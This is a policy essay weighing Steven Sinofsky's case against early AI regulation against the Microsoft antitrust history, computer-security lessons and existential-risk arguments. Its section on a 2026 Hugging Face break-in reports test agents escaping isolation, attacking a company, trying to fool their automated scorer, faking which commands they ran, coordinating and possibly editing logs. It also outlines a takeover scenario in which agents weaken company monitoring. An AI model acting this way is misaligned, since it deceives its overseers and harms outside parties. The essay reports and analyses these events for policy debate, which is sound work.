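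A few days after that ruling, the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead and that any necessary rules should be simple and predictable. This is close to what Sinofsky wants for AI. But the framework was a nonbinding policy statement, and it can't explain the web's earlier growth to tens of millions of users. It also left privacy mostly to companies' own promises, the choice that Whittaker blames for the surveillance business.

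The United States did not license websites or cap the network, and Sinofsky is right that this restraint was valuable. It worked alongside strict rules for the one company that could have blocked newcomers.

### United States v. Microsoft

The federal government's biggest intervention in the software business in the 1990s was its antitrust case against Microsoft, where Sinofsky worked at the time. The Federal Trade Commission began investigating in 1990 but deadlocked, and the Justice Department took over. In July 1994 the department sued Microsoft and settled the same day. It objected to contracts under which a PC maker paid Microsoft for every computer it shipped, even those without Microsoft's operating system, so that installing a rival's system meant paying twice.

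The settlement was a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that binds a company's future conduct. It banned those contracts. It also barred Microsoft from requiring PC makers to license another product in order to get Windows, but stated that this did not prohibit "developing integrated products". Judge Stanley Sporkin refused to approve the decree in February 1995. According to Time's *Tripping Up the Titan*, most antitrust experts expected a higher court to overrule him for exceeding his authority, and one did that June. The decree took effect in August, three days before Windows 95 went on sale.

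Nobody had settled what "integrated" meant. Microsoft required PC makers to take its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows 95, and said the browser was part of Windows. The Justice Department called it a separate product and went back to court in October 1997. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson sided with the department in December, but an appeals court reversed him in June 1998. The appeals judges considered a combination integrated if it plausibly offered benefits that customers could not get by combining the two products themselves.

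By then the Justice Department had started a much larger case. On May 18, 1998, it and 20 states sued Microsoft under the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law. They argued that Microsoft feared Netscape's browser because programs might one day run on it without needing Windows, and had therefore used its contracts with PC makers and internet providers to keep Netscape away from customers. The complaint quoted Microsoft's own emails at length. In *062. Split Up Microsoft*, a chapter of his memoir *Hardcore Software*, Sinofsky describes the complaint as a greatest-hits collection of "things we probably should not have said".

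Jackson found in November 1999 that Microsoft had a monopoly, because its market share was very large and stable, a high barrier kept rivals out, and customers had no practical alternative. In April 2000 he ruled that it had broken the law, and on June 7 he ordered it split into two companies, one for Windows and one for everything else, including Office. Sinofsky, who then worked on Office, read the order on his BlackBerry during a flight.

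On June 28, 2001, the appeals court canceled the breakup and removed Jackson from the case, because he had talked about it privately with reporters. It also threw out his finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers, and sent the bundling question back for fuller analysis. But all seven judges agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly.

The Justice Department gave up on a breakup that September and settled in November. Under the new consent decree, which a judge approved in 2002, Microsoft could no longer punish PC makers for installing rival software or hiding its icons. Microsoft also had to publish technical information that rivals' software needed to work with Windows.

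The decree was due to end in November 2007. That year the department called it a success, while six states asked for five more years, eWeek reported. In Hardcore Software's *063. Managing the Antitrust Verdict*, Sinofsky writes that Microsoft "voluntarily" accepted two more years. That is true of one part, but a judge extended much of the rest over the company's objection. After a further extension, oversight ended on May 12, 2011, according to Digital Trends' *Federal antitrust oversight of Microsoft formally ends*.

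### What Sinofsky says the case cost and taught

Sinofsky's 2023 essay on AI does not discuss the Microsoft case. He mentions only that he "long experienced the impact of regulation on innovation", so readers who treat the case as support for his position on AI would need to look at what he says about it elsewhere.

His memoir is surprisingly mild about the litigation, comparing it to a chronic illness with long quiet spells and occasional flare-ups, and denying that it was debilitating. He thought the worst part happened outside the office, where engineers had to defend Microsoft at family dinners and he telephoned the parents of college recruits to explain the case. When he moved to Windows in 2006, he found a team that judged every product decision in advance by how it would look in a legal process. He and his colleagues had wished someone could show that technology was unlike banks, oil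 or shoes, but he concludes that it "was not different". He even writes that "Regulation does work when it is eventually created through the system."

Sinofsky made a similar argument in a June 2025 interview, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *Steven Sinofsky on Microsoft's antitrust era, Apple's AI talent problem* (2025). He said the legal process moved too slowly to disrupt daily work, and that the real damage came from Microsoft's habit of putting Windows at the center of every decision. The summary describes this damage as self-inflicted but also says antitrust pressure caused it. If the pressure did cause it, the damage should be counted as a harm of the case.

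Sinofsky connects the Microsoft case to AI most directly in *215. Building Under Regulation* (2024), an essay about the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that sets rules in advance for very large technology companies. He says the law applies the precautionary principle, which he also considers the main force behind AI regulation, and that regulation "should be rooted in harm". He then describes what regulators made him build. Microsoft produced European editions of Windows without its media player, and almost nobody wanted them. A settings screen for choosing default programs, which came out of the American settlement, generated hundreds of bugs.

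The browser ballot, a screen offering European users a choice of browsers, annoyed Sinofsky most. Microsoft agreed to show it to settle a case that began in December 2007, when the Norwegian browser company Opera complained to the European Commission that Microsoft tied Internet Explorer to Windows. Sinofsky designed the screen himself and considered it "a ridiculous feature". A later update failed to display it because a programmer had written "greater than" where the code needed "greater than or equal to". The Commission fined Microsoft 561 million euros, about $730 million, though Sinofsky remembers the fines as billions of dollars.

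These stories are good evidence that regulators can design bad software and that intervention can be burdensome and clumsy, but they are weak evidence that early rules are worse than late ones, because none of them involves a preemptive rule. The American case and both European ones began with complaints about what Microsoft had already done, and officials brought them under competition law that was decades old. Sinofsky recommends the same procedure for AI.

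Sinofsky also complains that regulators acted too late, which is an argument either for regulating fast-moving technology sooner or for not regulating it at all. He says Europe's regulators arrived after the browser market had already changed, and that people in the industry saw the government's case against IBM, which ran from 1969 to 1982, as "solving the problem long after it mattered". The delay did not help Netscape, which AOL had bought by the time Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the law. AOL shut down most of Netscape in 2003.

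A fair test would compare early and late rules on the same problem. Apple's App Store comes close, since Europe regulates it under the Digital Markets Act while American courts have dealt with it case by case. Truth on the Market's *Brightline Rules and Case-by-Case Courts* (2026) concludes that the early results should make Americans hesitate to copy Europe. A ProMarket article reaches the opposite conclusion, noting that European iPhone owners can use app stores and programs that Americans can't get, and that many European developers pay Apple lower fees. They disagree partly because the first gives more weight to legal certainty and the cost of enforcement, while the second gives more weight to what users can now do.

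### Phones and Google

Bill Gates views the antitrust case much more negatively than Sinofsky does. In 2019 he said that without it, people would be using Windows Mobile instead of Android. He said that he had been too distracted and that Microsoft was three months late with a version Motorola would have put on a phone.

Thompson flatly rejects this. Microsoft released Pocket PC 2000, the ancestor of Windows Mobile, eight years before the first Android phone, so it had plenty of time. Thompson thinks Microsoft failed because Gates saw the phone as an accessory to the PC and gave it a shrunken copy of Windows, with a Start button. Eight years slightly overstates the lead, since Pocket PC 2000 ran on handheld organizers and the phone edition came two years later. But in a 2007 discussion with Steve Jobs, after Apple had announced the iPhone, Gates still expected people to need a second, larger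 device for serious work.

Sinofsky's recollections support Thompson's view. He says Microsoft tried to recreate Windows on a phone, and spent heavily on phones and web search but was "pointed in the wrong direction". In Hardcore Software's *092. Platform Disruption…While Building Windows 7*, he admits that he doubted the iPhone's touch keyboard when Apple announced the phone. He also writes that the failure of Internet Explorer "had nothing to do with regulation", and blames choices Microsoft made after releasing Windows XP in 2001. His account is credible partly because it doesn't help his case against regulators, although the choices he blames were made before he ran Windows.

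Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, takes a position somewhere between these views. In *Brad Smith discusses antitrust probe's impact on Microsoft*, he told Fried that depositions take time away from other work, and that a company learns only years later what it missed. The case almost certainly distracted Microsoft somewhat, but lost time does not explain why its phones looked like small PCs.

Others think the case did a lot of good. Tim Wu, a law professor who later advised Biden on competition, argued in *The Curse of Bigness* (2018) that it left room for Google and other young companies. In the early 2000s, more than nine in ten people browsed the web with Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or pressed PC makers not to promote Google's, but the decree and the memory of the trial made such tactics risky. In 2007, after Google complained under the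 decree, Microsoft agreed to make it easier for Windows Vista users to search their files with rival programs.

That episode came too late to explain Google's rise, and nobody can know for sure what an unrestrained Microsoft would have done. Google's search engine was also better. Still, Sinofsky's description of a Windows team that vetted everything for legal risk suggests that the case did restrain the company. That caution would have hurt Microsoft and helped its rivals, so Gates and Wu could both be partly right.

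### Brad Smith's opposite conclusion

Smith lived through the same history and now asks for more regulation. He became Microsoft's general counsel in 2002. The host in *Remarks by Brad Smith, Senior Vice President and General Counsel, Microsoft* recalls that Smith brought a more constructive tone to the company's dealings with officials. When Microsoft lost an important European ruling in 2007, Smith told reporters he "completely" agreed that competition law exists to promote choice and protect consumers, according to Fortune's *The Q&A with Microsoft counsel Brad Smith* (2007).

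He is not uncritical of government. In July 2026, after the export-control order against Anthropic, he said that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules, as Stan (2026), in *Brad Smith*, reported. That October he told the BBC that washing machines and cartons of milk face more safety rules than AI does. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, describes the three measures he proposed:

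- an emergency brake for AI systems that control autonomous devices or critical infrastructure, which both the AI companies and their cloud providers would operate
- a legal duty to write incident reports, and to tell the victims when AI agents escape control and break into their systems
- approval by government evaluators before a company releases a frontier model, which he called the most important of the three

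Smith used milk and aircraft as his examples, so the idea that the antitrust years shaped his view is an inference. The proposals conflict with Sinofsky's position to different degrees. Incident reports are made after something has gone wrong, and they would help provide the evidence of harm that Sinofsky asks for. The emergency brake is preemptive but leaves companies free to build what they like. Requiring approval before release is the "guilty until proven innocent" approach that he rejects.

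Sinofsky's suspicion of incumbents applies here too. Microsoft sells cloud computing and could afford inspections that would strain a small competitor. But the rules would also burden Microsoft, which would have to operate the brakes and submit its own frontier models for approval.

### Whether existing law is enough

In *Banning AI in Law School*, Sinofsky calls AI "already a governed and regulated technology", subject to the laws on liability, copyright, civil rights and antitrust. The July 2026 podcast by Sinofsky and colleagues makes the more cautious claim that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. He is right that using AI is no excuse, since a doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape a lawsuit by blaming the computer.

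Liability law covers a wide range of injuries. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a developer worth $50 billion would lose at most a tenth of the cost of a $500 billion accident.

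Civil rights law forbids discrimination in hiring whether a manager or a program does it, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, according to the federal agency that sued it. One applicant discovered this by applying again with a later date of birth and being offered an interview. The software turned away more than 200 people, and the company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

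Copyright law governs what developers may copy to train a model and some of what the model may reproduce, but it does not address whether the model is dangerous.

Antitrust law, one of the four bodies of law on Sinofsky's list, is partly preemptive. It mostly works after the fact, as it did with Microsoft, but since the 1970s companies planning a large merger have had to notify the government and wait. Officials can also sue to stop a merger that "may" substantially lessen competition.

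Medicine also has preemptive rules. Many diagnostic programs need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before anyone can sell them, so the patient in his example has some protection before the bad diagnosis and can sue afterward. That requirement depends on what the maker says the product is for, so a general-purpose model might answer the same medical question without clearance, as long as its developer doesn't market it as a medical device.

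## Existential risk and computer security

Some AI researchers think advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. Many of them want rules before anyone can demonstrate the harm, since a lawsuit cannot remedy an accident that kills everyone. In his 2023 essay, Sinofsky calls such people "technology doomsayers" and complains that they had won over the White House, something their predecessors never did at the start of the computer age.

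### Past false alarms

Sinofsky mainly argues that people feared every earlier technology and things turned out well. He adds that the best science fiction writers were also worried but remained optimists. One of his examples is "The Ultimate Computer", a *Star Trek* episode that he reads as a triumph of man over machine. That reading is somewhat strained, because in the episode a computer running a starship during a war game kills the crew of another ship before the captain talks it into shutting down.

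A run of false alarms does give a reason to doubt the next one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next alarm is true, which is 1/(*n* + 2) if all *n* earlier alarms were false. That is about 4.5 percent after 20 false alarms and about 1 percent after 100. These figures are only illustrative, because the rule assumes that the alarms are all alike and that one started with no idea how often alarms come true. But even a 1 percent chance of disaster can be too high to accept, as it would be for most people deciding whether to board a plane.

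Warnings of extinction also differ from the earlier alarms Sinofsky cites, which all concerned technologies whose failures people could repair. He recalls that early spreadsheets had bugs, but users learned to check the results and the makers worked hard to get the math right. After extinction, nobody would be left to make such corrections or to record what happened, so any record people can consult will show that humanity survived, however great the danger was.

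None of this shows that AI is dangerous. Anyone can claim that an invention, unlike earlier ones, will do permanent damage, and no list of past cases could refute that. People who claim this about AI need to explain how the catastrophe would happen and offer evidence for the steps.

### Describing software as if it were human

Sinofsky thinks much of the fear of AI comes from the language people use to describe it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Sinofsky (2025) praised a paper of the same name by Apple researchers and wrote that treating AI as human had been bad for the field. He joked that "Clippy walked so today's AI could run", referring to the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help in Microsoft Office.

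The Apple researchers gave "reasoning" models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, and made them harder by adding disks. Beyond a certain size the models failed completely, and they wrote out less reasoning as they approached that point. Critics replied that the test was partly unfair. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767, more than the models had room to print, and some versions of another puzzle had no solution. The models tested are also long out of date.

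Sinofsky returned to the subject in *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism* (August 30, 2026), writing in its summary that AI changes the "speed and scale" of computer security but not the fundamental nature of the problem. a16z also lists a conversation with him titled "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate".

The argument for existential risk depends on a capable system pursuing some target in ways its makers did not intend and can't stop. A system can do harm without having feelings, as computer worms did when they shut down large parts of the internet. Saying that a model "wants" to survive does suggest an instinct like an animal's, which nobody built into it, but the argument doesn't rely on that instinct.

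### The demand for legislation

Sinofsky ends his 2023 essay by challenging the "existentialists" to go through the legislative process and test their concerns democratically if they think they have enough evidence. This is a fair complaint about an executive order, which is issued without a recorded debate.

But a vote shows whether lawmakers are persuaded, and lawmakers can overestimate or underestimate a danger. Some have been persuaded since 2023. The EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Both laws meet Sinofsky's demand for a democratic process, but they break his rule about demonstrated harm because lawmakers passed them before a catastrophe. He does not explain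 which principle should prevail when a legislature decides to act on a forecast.

### Nuclear power and genetic engineering

The technology journalist Ian Betteridge replied that many fields restrict research in advance and are right to. In a passage that Nick Heer quotes in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I*, Betteridge doubts that anyone could get a permit for an experimental reactor in the middle of a city. But MIT has run one in Cambridge, Massachusetts, since 1958, and undergraduates help operate another at Reed College in Portland, Oregon. Both have federal licenses, so his example supports his point better than he realized, because it shows that a license requirement can let risky research go ahead even in a city.

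Heer adds that "AI" is too vague a term to regulate, since it covers chatbots, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Sinofsky agrees, and says the definition in Biden's order would cover a 1981 spreadsheet that gave advice on buying and selling stocks.

Sinofsky draws the opposite lesson from nuclear technology. He writes that the United States has plenty of warheads but few nuclear power plants, and that the government chose this. Caution did do serious harm, because shifting safety rules raised the cost of reactors, and the coal plants that ran in their place have killed far more people through air pollution than nuclear accidents have. But the United States has more than 90 power reactors, the most of any country, and Congress helped the industry in 1957 by capping its liability for accidents. Utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident,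 partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had forecast.

Nuclear technology is an imperfect guide to AI. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, both depend on scarce inputs, enriched fuel and advanced chips respectively, but AI has no equivalent of the line between civil and military nuclear programs. Ordinary reactor fuel is not enriched enough for a bomb, whereas a model that finds a software flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker.

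RAND, a policy research institute, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. It concluded that the right model depends on facts about AI that people still dispute. Nuclear-style controls might suit AI if it could cause serious, widespread harm and needs large physical resources to build, while the internet's lighter approach might suit it if the risks are small. By comparing AI mostly with microprocessors, databases and the internet, Sinofsky assumes that the risks are small, which his opponents deny.

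Sinofsky leaves out genetic engineering, a comparison that complicates both sides' arguments. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary pause on some experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar, California, the next year, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded. The feared microbes never appeared. The agency began relaxing the rules within three years, and by 1982 drug companies were selling human insulin made by bacteria. The alarm was exaggerated, as Sinofsky would expect, but the industry flourished despite the preemptive rules, probably because officials loosened them as the evidence came in.

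### Trustworthy Computing and the worms

Computer security is the field Sinofsky knows best and the closest test of his advice to wait. He contrasts "Trustworthy AI", which he compares to a precrime unit, with Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing program, whose engineers worked on known faults. He dates the program to 2000, but Bill Gates announced it in a January 2002 memo, after the ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Nimda attacks had done enormous damage.

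In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) describes the harm caused by waiting. He worked on security at an investment bank in January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm infected almost every vulnerable machine on the internet in less than ten minutes. The bank cut itself off from the internet for a week. Healey cites an estimate that the worms of 1999 to 2004 caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars. He says customers and policymakers had to push Microsoft to reform. When it did, 8,500 employees stopped adding features to Windows for two months while the company trained them to write safer software.

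The $250 billion is the total damage, and no rule would have prevented all of it. How much an earlier rule could have saved depends on what engineers knew and what they could have done about it.

The software industry had the experience Sinofsky asks for more than a decade before Trustworthy Computing. Easterly (2025), in *The End of Cybersecurity*, points to the Morris worm of November 1988, which crippled much of the early internet and exposed the consequences of badly designed software. One of its methods was the buffer overflow, in which an attacker sends a program more data than it has set aside room for, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all used buffer overflows 13 to 16 years later. In 1991 the National Research Council published *Computers at Risk*, which called for generally accepted security principles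 that software makers could follow.

What they could have done is harder to settle. Sinofsky is right that compulsory updates were not feasible in 1990. A more secure design did exist. Second Thoughts' *We’re In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes how Microsoft could not fix Windows 95 and instead moved its users to the Windows NT line, a change that took until the 2000s. Windows NT had come out in 1993, two years before Windows 95, but it needed about three times as much memory, which was expensive. It also would not have stopped the Code Red, Slammer, Blaster and Sasser worms, which all attacked NT or its successors.

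Sinofsky could cite an early federal rule as a strong example of officials regulating the wrong thing. In 1987 the government told federal agencies that by 1992 their computers had to meet a Defense Department security rating called C2. The rating covered things like passwords and records of who had opened which file, but it did little about buffer overflows. Windows NT earned the rating in 1995, but only for a machine with no network connection.

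Other measures were available and easy to adopt. Windows XP shipped in October 2001 with a firewall that could have blocked Blaster and Sasser, but Microsoft left it off by default until 2004. Windows 2000 Server installed the web server software that Code Red spread through, whether or not the customer needed it. By the late 1990s, it would have been technically possible to require that programs refuse connections from the internet unless the owner allowed them. But a regulator might not have thought of this rule, and Slammer would probably have done much of its damage anyway, because many owners had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released six months earlier.

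Microsoft also had less reason to hurry than its customers did, because its licenses disclaimed most liability and the customers paid for the damage. Engineers learned from experience which defaults were dangerous, but Microsoft changed them only under outside pressure.

### The pace of progress and products in use

In 2023 Sinofsky argued that AI was not advancing quickly enough to need urgent action. He wrote that, however fast people believed it was moving, it was not growing at the exponential rates of microprocessors, data storage or the early web. Under Moore's law, for example, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

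METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long skilled people take to do the same tasks, which are mostly in software. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about a hundredfold in two years, compared with one doubling under Moore's law. Growth was slower when Sinofsky wrote, but METR found in a 2025 study that time horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 onward, still more than three times as fast as Moore's law.

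Researchers can count transistors directly, but a time horizon depends on which tasks they choose and how often they require the model to succeed. In the 2025 study, horizons were about five times shorter when METR required success 80 percent of the time. Doubling a model's horizon does not make it twice as useful, just as doubling a chip's transistors does not always make it twice as fast. Moore's law also held for decades, while METR's trend covers about seven years. Sinofsky's claim that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's abilities in 2023 was better supported, and METR itself says that the best models are getting harder to measure. His confident comparison with microprocessors was still wrong by the best measure available.

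He also wrote that AI had "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems". This was untrue, and in the same essay he mentions AI products that had been on the market for less than a year. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users that month. A judge had already fined two New York lawyers for citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT, and Detroit police had arrested an innocent man in 2020 after facial recognition software picked out his photo. These problems were small compared with the dangers in Biden's order, which may be what Sinofsky meant.

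### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No person had told them to. METR found that about 700 agents took part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

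In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, says most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. She had assumed they were after the answers to their exercises, but the agents had already found a way to get those and were trying to keep the scorer from detecting it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

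The break-in is a demonstrated harm, the kind of evidence Sinofsky asks for before anyone writes a rule. His standard also has a gap, because he looks for problems in products on the market. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal test, so a rule about selling or using AI products might not have covered them.

Cotra goes much further and thinks that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to hide a lasting copy of themselves inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as staff hand over more of their work.

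The July attack is weak evidence for most of that sequence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. Her "more than halfway" expresses how alarmed she was, since nobody can measure that distance. But the agents did escape, cooperate in large numbers and tamper with records, all of which a skeptic could have called speculation before July. This should make the later steps somewhat more believable, but it doesn't show that they will happen, let alone that they would end in extinction.

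Sinofsky's warning about describing AI in human terms applies to Cotra's references to "peer altruism" and to agents making "sacrifices" for the group. In plainer terms, some agents ran experiments that spoiled their own attempts at the exercise, often because other agents had asked them to, and the others used the results. The events are just as bad for Hugging Face when described this way, but the description no longer suggests a loyalty that would last beyond the test, for which the records give little evidence.

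Learning from experience also requires collecting evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to look only at July 7 to 13. Cotra says they can't rule out that agents succeeded in editing their logs later. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones. People who want to wait for evidence before regulating AI have a particular reason to support this proposal.

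### AI as normal technology

Sinofsky's claim that AI changes the speed and scale of security but not its nature has good support from people who work in the field. Easterly, who used to run the US government's cybersecurity agency, argues that the country has a software quality problem, because hackers still exploit the same kinds of flaws as decades ago. Healey expects AI to bring back the age of worms, which defenders have survived once. He thinks that even with AI, attackers will struggle to stay hidden for long inside a well-defended network. Once AI has helped find and fix the old flaws, software may be much safer than it is now.

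But speed can decide whether a defense works. According to Healey, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take 243 days on average to install a fix. He expects years of "hell" before any recovery. Schneier (2026) makes the related point in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that people designed institutions for the pace of human thought. Attackers also don't have to wait for better models, since Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that existing ones can carry out sophisticated attacks.

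The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best general case for a position like Sinofsky's in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades. A new ability can appear suddenly in a laboratory, but businesses have to build products around it, reorganize their work and satisfy safety rules, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think this delay gives society time to adapt. They also think people can control powerful AI with familiar methods such as monitoring, audits and strict limits on what it may access, even if nobody can guarantee that it has the right goals.

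This is a stronger argument than a list of false alarms because it explains why AI should resemble earlier technologies. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against part of it, since the agents got past their isolation, though OpenAI may have isolated them badly. Delayed adoption also gives less protection against harm that comes from inside the laboratory.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on who may build AI, which they fear would concentrate power in a few companies, but they favor government action to gather better evidence and make society more resilient. The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, likewise denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can build a superintelligent machine but thinks that trying to build one can do damage. One can therefore reject the warnings of extinction and still want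 some rules for AI laboratories.

A 2021 proposal would suit people who are unsure. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that governments build their own capacity to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems. This would not limit what anyone may build. Governments would still need staff who understand the technology and, for unreleased models, access that companies might refuse unless the law required it. Since 2023, Britain has had a government institute that tests leading models. Microsoft, Sinofsky's former employer, has moved in this direction too. In *From capability to responsibility* (2026), it calls for stronger risk assessments before AI models are deployed and for close collaboration with governments.
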